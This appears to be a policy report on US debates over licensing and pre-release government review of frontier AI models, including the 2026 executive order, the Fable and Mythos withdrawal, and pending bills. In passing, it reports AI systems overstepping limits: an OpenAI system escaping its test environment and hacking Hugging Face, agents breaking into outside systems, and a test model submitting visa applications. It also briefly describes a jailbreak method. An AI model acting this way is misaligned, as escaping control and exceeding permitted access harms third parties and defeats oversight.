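In 2025, Altman said he was nervous about governments setting standards too early and wanted the industry to work them out before an official body adopted them. He did not offer a lighter form of approval. Asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

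His original condition for licensing, the approach of artificial general intelligence, does not explain the change either. OpenAI's models were much more capable two years later, so by that standard the case for a licence had become stronger.

Altman gave two explanations. He said that if rules held American companies back, people would use a better product from somewhere else. He also told Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that he had become more afraid that policy could go too far as he "learned more about how the world works". Outsiders have suggested less flattering motives. Commentary collected by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* includes a guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood. That is plausible, but nobody has documented it.

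Altman also said that people want products that are generally safe and do not expect to test an aeroplane themselves before boarding. The example was awkward because aircraft designs need certification before sale, which is the system that *Certified Safe* proposed copying.

Brad Smith of Microsoft, another witness, also changed course. In September 2023 he praised the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which then had licensing as its first pillar. In 2025 he agreed with Altman and warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels", which he said would slow innovation.

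The debate had moved so far that Schatz, replying to the witnesses, said he did not think anybody, even on the Democratic side, was proposing "European style preapproval". Europe does not require approval before the release of a general-purpose model, but neither party's senators seemed to want the label. By September 2026 Altman was more welcoming to government involvement. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that he called a voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process". But OpenAI could have withdrawn from that review, which it could not do under a licensing requirement.

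### Which explanations fit the dates?

**The change of administration** is the best-documented cause of the repeal of Biden's order, which Trump revoked within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. CIO Dive reports that he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the administration then spent its first year dismantling Biden's other work on AI safety. But before the inauguration, Biden had already chosen to require reporting rather than licences, a Senate group led by the Democratic majority leader had declined to adopt licensing, and a Democratic governor had vetoed SB 1047. The election made a revival of licensing much less likely in 2025, but it came too late to explain why licensing had stalled.

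**Rivalry with China** has a similar problem with timing, because China's progress probably hardened opposition to licensing in 2025 more than it caused the earlier retreat. In 2023, senators could use China as an argument for wider controls. Graham told Altman that Congress would "never quite get this right" unless it also did something about Chinese research, and Altman agreed that some controls needed to apply globally. By 2025, the rivalry was a stated reason against licensing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model that January, which made the competition look much closer, and Altman later told Cruz that American models were ahead by "not a huge amount of time".

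**The lack of an agreed test** was a problem from the start, as Altman's written answers of June 2023 showed. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that an executive order of June 2026 began building the government benchmark that a workable mandatory system would need, so there was still no agreed test at that point. This is good evidence that a licensing law would have been hard to write, but weaker evidence about why politicians lost interest, because tests were no better in May 2023, when senators from both parties were enthusiastic. The difficulty may have mattered more once their staff had to turn a one-page framework into a statute, but this is an inference.

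**Lobbying by companies, investors and open-source developers** fits the state decisions best. Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and many developers who build on freely available models opposed SB 1047. They feared the bill would hold developers who published their models' weights responsible for what strangers did with them. OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. The Anthropic letter and the amendments that followed are unusually direct evidence of a company's influence on the bill's text. The evidence that lobbying led to the veto is weaker, because Newsom heard from the opponents but his published reasons were about which models the bill covered. In New York, the ban disappeared after months of lobbying. The lobbying plausibly contributed, though Hochul may also have wanted to match California.

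**The absence of a disaster** may also have weakened support for licensing, though this is harder to document because politicians seldom say publicly that they have become less worried. Many of the fears at the 2023 hearing concerned elections. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said she had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in her state, and the tweet it wrote sent voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. The 2024 presidential election passed without clear evidence that AI falsehoods had changed the result. No one could point to an AI equivalent of the poisonings that led to the 1938 drug law, either.

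The lack of a visible danger probably did a lot to weaken the case for licensing in 2024 and 2025, since one such danger later seems to have shifted White House policy in a few months. In spring 2026, the White House began moving toward reviewing frontier models before release, although the president and the rivalry with China were the same as before. The biggest change was in what the models could do. CIO Dive attributes the shift to Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed officials. But the result was a voluntary review, so an alarming model was evidently not enough by itself to bring licensing back.

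**Disclosure was easier to pass than licensing.** A state can require a company to publish its safety framework without hiring scientists to judge it or setting a limit on acceptable risk. The leading developers already published such frameworks, so the rule required little new work from them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported New York's law after Hochul signed it. The compromise in New York is documented, but the claim that disclosure drew support away from licensing is an inference, since many of the legislators who voted for disclosure might otherwise have passed nothing.

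The most convincing account combines these explanations in two stages. In 2023 and 2024, licensing needed an act of Congress and a set of tests, but its supporters had neither a finished bill nor a disaster to force the issue, which gave opponents time to organise. In 2025, few politicians wanted to defend pre-release approval because of the new administration and closer competition with China, while the states could at least agree on disclosure.

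### Popular with voters, but not law

The public did not obviously change its mind. Anderljung and colleagues cited both the January 2022 poll, in which 52% favoured advance approval, and an April 2023 survey that put support at 70%. Because these were separate surveys, the difference is only weak evidence that support rose after ChatGPT appeared.

In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Another 2025 poll, by the Future of Life Institute, found that about three-quarters of adults favoured strong regulation like that of medicines. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its choice of questions calls for some caution, but Gallup also found broad support for safety rules.

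Biden's order shows that this kind of support can do little to protect a policy. In autumn 2023, the AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, found that 69% of voters supported the order and 15% opposed it. Among Republicans, 64% supported it, but Trump revoked it 15 months later.

Licensing probably lost momentum partly because voters care less about AI rules than about other issues. Suppose 70% of a district's voters favour approval before release, but only one in 100 of those would change their vote because of it. A politician who supports the idea gains at most 0.7 percentage points. If that support prompts a well-funded campaign against the politician, on any subject, that moves 2% of voters, the politician loses more votes than they gain, even though most voters favour approval.

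These numbers are invented, but the threat was real by 2025. Leading the Future, a political funding network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced plans to oppose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. A particular legislator therefore faced the consequences of supporting a strict law, while the law's benefits would be spread over millions of people who might never notice them.

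Pollsters also ask about a general principle, without the details that legislators have to settle. People who say they want something like the FDA have not been asked whether the agency should cover models with published weights, how long a review may take, or who pays if the agency wrongly delays a useful model. Each of those choices could reduce support below 70%. The broader questions do not distinguish approval from disclosure, so a voter who told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety might be satisfied with SB 53.

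## Did the White House review of 2026 act as a licence?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but only to selected partners, because attackers could have used its hacking ability. According to Axios (2026), the company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Some officials in the Trump administration now wanted the government to examine such models before the public could use them.

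### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying a possible executive order on future models that might create security weaknesses. Taken literally, he was describing model approval, since the models would be released once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

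The draft order that leaked later that month contained nothing of the kind. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes it as mostly about strengthening the government's own computer systems. Developers could choose to show the government a new model up to 90 days before release, so that defenders could find and repair weaknesses before attackers got the model. Tech Policy Press found one mandatory provision, which told the Attorney General to enforce computer crime law against people who use AI to break into systems. That provision placed no duty on developers.

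Some of the president's allies thought even this went too far. The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, then cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in March, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could become a licence. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reported that their arguments appealed to officials at the National Economic Council, which Hassett runs, and to some of the vice president's staff. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*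 (2026) gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation".

These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, but they agree about Sacks's role. They also show that the industry was divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the order. Trump's supporters were divided too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right had asked for mandatory testing.

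The draft's critics made the practical point that a 90-day period could leave CAISI with several models to test at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute noted that companies had recently released six models within three months. If the government had had each model for 90 days, CAISI would have had about six to test at once, compared with about two under a 30-day limit.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. IAPP noted that it cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Sacks now praised the order, writing that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), a post on the conservative media site NewsBusters.

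### What the order says about frontier models

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

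The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and work with the government to choose those partners, which might include banks or companies that run power grids.

If Northfield had used this process for Larch, it could have asked the NSA in July whether the model was covered and given the government access in August. The partners might then have had a few weeks to repair their systems before the public release. The order doesn't provide for anyone to accept or reject Larch at the end of August. The NSA decides only whether a model is covered, and the order sets no standard that covered models must meet.

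Secrecy makes the process harder to plan for. Northfield can work out before training whether Larch will exceed 10^26 operations, but it cannot run a classified benchmark itself. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the government could widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

Section 3 ends with the clause that Sacks praised, under which nothing in the section may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause is narrower than Sacks suggested, because it stops section 3 from giving any agency the power to create a licence but does not stop an agency from using a power it already has. Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' powers under other laws and provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

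### Eighteen days without Fable

The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers ten days later. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The government had helped test Fable before release, and Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic had received "explicit approval to deploy".

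On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent that the models could be jailbroken. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At 1 pm the next day, according to an Anthropic source, the government phoned the company and told it to withdraw both models within 90 minutes because of a national security threat. Anthropic asked what the threat was, but the government would not explain or back down. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm customers had lost access.

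The letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the same day, required a licence to export either model or to transfer it to a foreign national inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, and the restriction on foreigners had the effect of a recall. A company that already knew its customers' nationality might have kept serving Americans.

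An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security. Other officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the new executive order, although the process was voluntary.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The company argued that recalling models for jailbreaks like this would stop nearly all new releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute.

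Anthropic later tested Amazon's findings on other models. In one case, Fable had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but some outsiders agreed with its assessment. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 40 security specialists signed a letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions.

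Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by describing its product as a munition. That description may explain why officials took the warning seriously, but it doesn't show that Amazon had found anything new.

### How the models came back

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

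According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI program that checks requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the department had just treated as inadequate.

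Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and contribute staff and computing power to government testing. The company presented these as its own commitments, some of which continued earlier work. In a licensing system, a regulator might well have made them conditions of the licence, and the public could have checked whether other companies had to meet them too.

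Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the language of licensing when he wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox, a company that sells secure email. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, was glad that the restrictions were gone but thought the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

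### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government dealt with OpenAI differently. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June and, according to a source, wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model. Two weeks earlier, other officials had overridden the approval for Fable after three days.

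OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to a small group of customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company sent the customers' names to the government and received feedback on them. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, described this as approval "customer by customer".

The flagship version, Sol, had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It found possible weaknesses in the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not turn them into a working attack. Axios's source said the government stepped in because the model was "Mythos-like". No company could have measured its model against that standard in advance.

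CAISI did more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release GPT-5.6. The model went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the source's account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

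That was legally true. OpenAI called its participation voluntary, though it said such a process should not become "the long-term default". But when it agreed to wait, its main rival's best models were still offline because of a government order. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before that order. The company may have waited out of fear, or because it expected cooperation to be the quickest route to a full launch. The public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

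### The summer framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline. It would not publish the text, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff went through the framework with companies including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller firms, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

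The known details of the framework come from people briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), they said it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". During the 30 days, the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

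Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This lets testers examine the safeguards that customers will encounter, but it leaves little time for repairs that take more than a few weeks. The lack of a single office is a bigger weakness, since Anthropic had learned in June that clearance from one part of the government did not protect it from another.

The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. The government would want to see Larch before Northfield sold access to it, but the framework would not cover Larch if Northfield planned to publish its weights, which no one could withdraw afterwards. A review meant to keep dangerous hacking tools from attackers should be stricter about published weights than about paid access.

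Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers feared customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". A voluntary review could then give large companies some of the commercial benefit of a licence, even if the government never refused anyone.

### What the Super Intelligence Force changed

In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding". Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to carry out the accord. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security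 standards.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

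The main practical addition is a reporting system through which AI companies would warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. All of this concerns what companies do after something goes wrong. At its first meeting, the task force did nothing to clarify the pre-release review or turn it into an approval process.

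### Four marks of a licence

A licence normally involves a legal duty to apply, a standard for judging applications, a decision that binds the applicant, and a way to appeal. The order and the two episodes in June compare as follows:

| | Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | None | Yes, for access by foreign nationals | None; the White House made a request |
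| Standard | A secret threshold for which models to review; no known pass mark | None published | None published |
| Decision | Only on whether a model is covered | Yes: a ban, a partial return and a full return | In practice, on who could use the preview; the White House denies giving permission |
| Appeal | None | Private negotiation | Private negotiation |

The order did not formally create a licence. The Fable directive did, in the literal sense that Anthropic needed an export licence, but it had no published standard, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait with GPT-5.6, but it did so while officials reviewed its customers.

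Londoño of the Cato Institute called the result "a licensing system in disguise". Two other critics had taken similar views in June. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab saw a "backdoor licensing regime" built from old legal powers, and Dean Ball thought an informal one had existed in the United States since Mythos. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also treats the order and the directive as parts of one shift, in which governments increasingly handle access to AI as a security matter.

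Londoño goes too far in arguing that the Fable case shows companies will probably face retaliation if they do not submit to the tests. Anthropic had submitted to them, but it refused a sudden demand to withdraw the models. The case is better evidence that cooperating with the testers gives a company little protection if a different official hears something alarming after the launch.

The opposite view is that the June directive was an isolated use of trade powers. It named two models from one company and lasted 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Export controls are also narrower than a licence to release, because a company that can tell which users are American can still give them the model. Later reviews seem to have gone more smoothly. Google showed the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing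 it in July, and Altman spoke well of the review of Astra in September.

This view explains the Fable directive better than it explains GPT-5.6. The White House got OpenAI to wait without using trade powers, while the Fable ban was still in force. An unstated threat can still influence a company, though it is hard to say how much it influenced OpenAI. Suppose a new model earns $5 million a day. A 13-day delay costs $65 million, and an 18-day ban costs $90 million. If the company cared only about those sales, it would agree to wait only if it thought that refusing made a ban at least 72% likely. A real company would also worry about investors and about losing customers who need a reliable service, so a much smaller chance of a ban would be enough to make it wait. Bove notes that Anthropic faced the risk of another shutdown as it planned to sell shares.

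Cato's description therefore fits the four weeks from 12 June to 9 July fairly well. The government decided who could use two companies' best models, and both companies had to satisfy officials before a full release. The description fits the following months less well, because there is no public evidence that the government refused or delayed another model under the framework. But the Commerce Department kept the power it had used against Anthropic, and the August framework included no published test for when the department might use that power again.

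## Which current proposals would let the US government block a model?

Congress has never passed a law for blocking AI models. The Commerce Department used export controls to take Fable offline, and the White House could only ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Several bills and outlines would give the government clearer powers. The weakest would make companies hand over a model for testing, and the strictest would forbid them to develop an advanced model without a permit.

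### A compulsory test with no pass mark

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework had licensing as its first pillar, introduced a much narrower bill on 29 September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it.

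The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, provide materials that could include a model's code, training data and weights. These duties would apply once a company takes steps to start a training run. *Certified Safe* also placed its hypothetical agency in the Energy Department.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would bar anyone from releasing a covered system without meeting these duties. It sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for violations and no maximum, whereas the 2024 bill from Romney and his colleagues made $1 million a day the maximum. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a company that refused to hand over a model's weights would owe the fine even if it never released the model.

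A developer could release a model that did badly in the tests. The bill bans release only if the developer fails to take part or to provide what the department asks for. The programme collects data, gives the developer a formal report and recommends ways to contain the risks, but the bill sets no pass mark and doesn't require anyone to follow the recommendations. If the department's testers confirmed in August that Larch can write working attacks, Northfield could still release it in September.

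The wording leaves room for delay because the bill does not define what counts as taking part or set a deadline for the tests. An Energy Secretary who wanted to hold Larch back could argue that Northfield has not taken part until the testing is complete, or could keep asking for more materials. A court might well reject either tactic, but the bill has no appeal procedure. Northfield would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit and either wait for the result or risk the daily fine.

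The tests would also be a poor basis for refusing models if Congress later added that power. They estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include threats to critical infrastructure but also any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, as almost every model sometimes does. This breadth does little harm in a research programme, but it would let an official block nearly any model if such incidents became grounds for refusal.

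The 2023 framework would have required companies to have a licence, but it did not define which models needed one. The bill clearly defines the models it covers but does not require a licence. It includes licensing only as one of the subjects on which the Energy Secretary must send Congress recommendations within 360 days. The programme must also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

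The two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

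Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has a bill of similar strength. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a developer would have to give the NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed available. The bill covers models based on what they can do, so a developer could not avoid it by using less computation. But King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that release would not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, so the developer could release the model after 21 days whatever the NSA had found.

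### Stopping a model in an emergency

Two bills introduced in the House in July 2026 would let the government intervene before a model is released. That month, an OpenAI system that included an unreleased model broke out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A rule that applied only at release would have taken effect too late to prevent this.

A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without a working switch could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order could face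 up to $20 million.

The bill lets the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide which companies, models and incidents to cover. That is a broad responsibility for an agency that still lacked access to Claude Mythos weeks after the model's release. Neither a recall nor a kill switch would affect copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, is far more detailed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, developed it from a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Most of the bill concerns disclosure and auditing. Developers would report on each new frontier model when they release it, and the largest would also hire an "independent verification organisation", a private auditor licensed by the government,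 to judge whether their safety measures are good enough.

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or escaping control.

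How strict the standard is depends on the bill's odd definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could be years away. An official could then block almost any model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. A judge who gave "imminent" its everyday meaning would allow far fewer orders. Congress could remove the doubt by stating how soon the harm must be likely to happen.

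An order would normally go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days.
3. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, show the company the information behind the order and carry the burden of proof.
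4. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with written findings, for up to 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then appeal.

If the Secretary stopped Alder, which would earn Northfield $5 million a day, the provisional order could cost Northfield $225 million before any court could review it, except on constitutional grounds. A final order issued on the last possible day would extend the stoppage to 135 days and raise the loss to $675 million before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. In court, Northfield would have to show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful, which is harder than persuading a judge that the Secretary was probably wrong.

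The process would give Northfield more than Anthropic got in June. Each order must describe the danger and set conditions for lifting the order. It must also describe any repair that could remove the danger, which would make it partly a corrective order. An order can apply to particular users or uses, so the Secretary could let Alder's 200 security firms keep using the model while everyone else waited. Defying an order would be unprofitable, because the penalty of up to $10 million a day is twice what Alder would earn.

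### Would the FRONTIER Act have prevented the Fable ban?

Under the Act, the Secretary would have had to serve Anthropic with an order stating its basis and explain in writing why there was no time for notice. An official could not have just phoned the company and demanded that it withdraw two models within 90 minutes. But a provisional order can last 45 days and the ban lasted 18, so the government could still have imposed the same ban and lifted it before any judge could review whether the evidence was good enough.

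The Act is also meant to stop officials from bypassing this process. Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Had the Act been law, Anthropic could have sued immediately over an export directive issued for that reason.

This protection has a gap because it depends on the government's reason for acting. In June, officials referred to a threat to national security. If they claimed that a model posed a smaller danger, below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the exclusivity rule would not apply, and they could still use export controls. A company might therefore have less protection when the alleged danger is smaller. The rule also does little about requests like the one to OpenAI, because the Act's remedy is to make improper restrictions unenforceable,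 and requests are already unenforceable.

The bill's largest weakness as a safety measure is that nobody has to decide, before a release, whether a model should reach the public. Sexton objects that the bill "never" requires an auditor or the government to make that decision. Northfield could release Larch in September without hearing from anyone. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary does not have to act.

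*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, makes the related complaint that the government would learn about many incidents that had harmed nobody, such as the theft of a model's weights, but could act only on very large dangers. A power to issue corrective orders for less serious problems would help, since a fault in Larch's safeguards might be worth fixing even if it could not cause a billion dollars of damage.

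The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Like the 2024 Senate bill, it would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with slightly less compute until Congress changed the law.

The Secretary, a political appointee, would make the final decision. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary also appoints, but doesn't need that person's agreement. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, criticises the bill for doing so little to set up the office that would run the system. Emergency orders would depend on technical judgments made in a few days, so a weak office would be a problem for both the public and the companies.

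### The Senate's talks on blocking releases

Republican Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed letting the government block certain models before release. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays what aides and others close to the talks told Reuters about the senators' draft. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

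Cruz's part in this is surprising because he asked Altman a hostile question about prior approval in May 2025. The two positions can be compatible if the government may block an exceptional model while other models go on sale without permission. Cruz described the talks as being about biological and nuclear threats.

If companies also had to wait for the government to finish its tests, this would in effect be model approval. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing about who would run the tests and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

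Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups wrote to the Senate on 16 September with what they called their minimum demands. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent evaluators to examine the most advanced models, and states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. The last demand conflicts with the draft, which would override state AI laws. The groups wanted more examination of models before companies use or release them, but their minimum demands did not include approval before every release.

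The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). It was unclear then whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

### Vetting every frontier model

Sexton's memo for Third Way, a centre-left think tank, goes further than the Senate draft by requiring an evaluator to decide whether each frontier model is safe to release. A model that failed could not go on sale. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could do the vetting. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be reversible as far as possible.

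The proposal would create a veto, held by either CAISI or the auditors. Sexton writes that the aim is not to give the government "a standing veto", because the White House effectively has one already. Under the proposal, officials could no longer block a model because of a phone call from a competitor, and every company would face the same review.

Sexton sees drawbacks in both arrangements. CAISI could use classified information easily but would be open to pressure from the White House. Private auditors might be quicker and more independent of politicians, but the companies they audit would pay them. In either case, Sexton wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year, more than the $84 million that IFP estimated for its full list of tasks. The memo leaves the pass mark and the appeal procedure, the two hardest parts of an approval law, to Congress.

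Hinton made a similar call in October for FDA-style approval. A process modeled closely on the FDA's would be stricter than Sexton's proposal, because a company would also have to show that a model's benefits justify its risks.

Amodei wants controls at an earlier stage. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 he called on AI companies to slow the pace of improvement and promised outside evaluators internal access to Anthropic's systems. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a law that would require frontier developers to accept risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside their companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

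That wait would affect Northfield more than a rule about releases would. If Larch counted as a much stronger model, Northfield's engineers could not use it on 1 June to build a successor, and would have to wait until some time between the end of July and the end of August. The rule would need a workable test of "much stronger" and inspectors who could tell whether engineers were complying.

A wait required by Congress would also expose companies to much less antitrust risk than one they agreed on among themselves. After Amodei and Altman pledged to slow down, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating.

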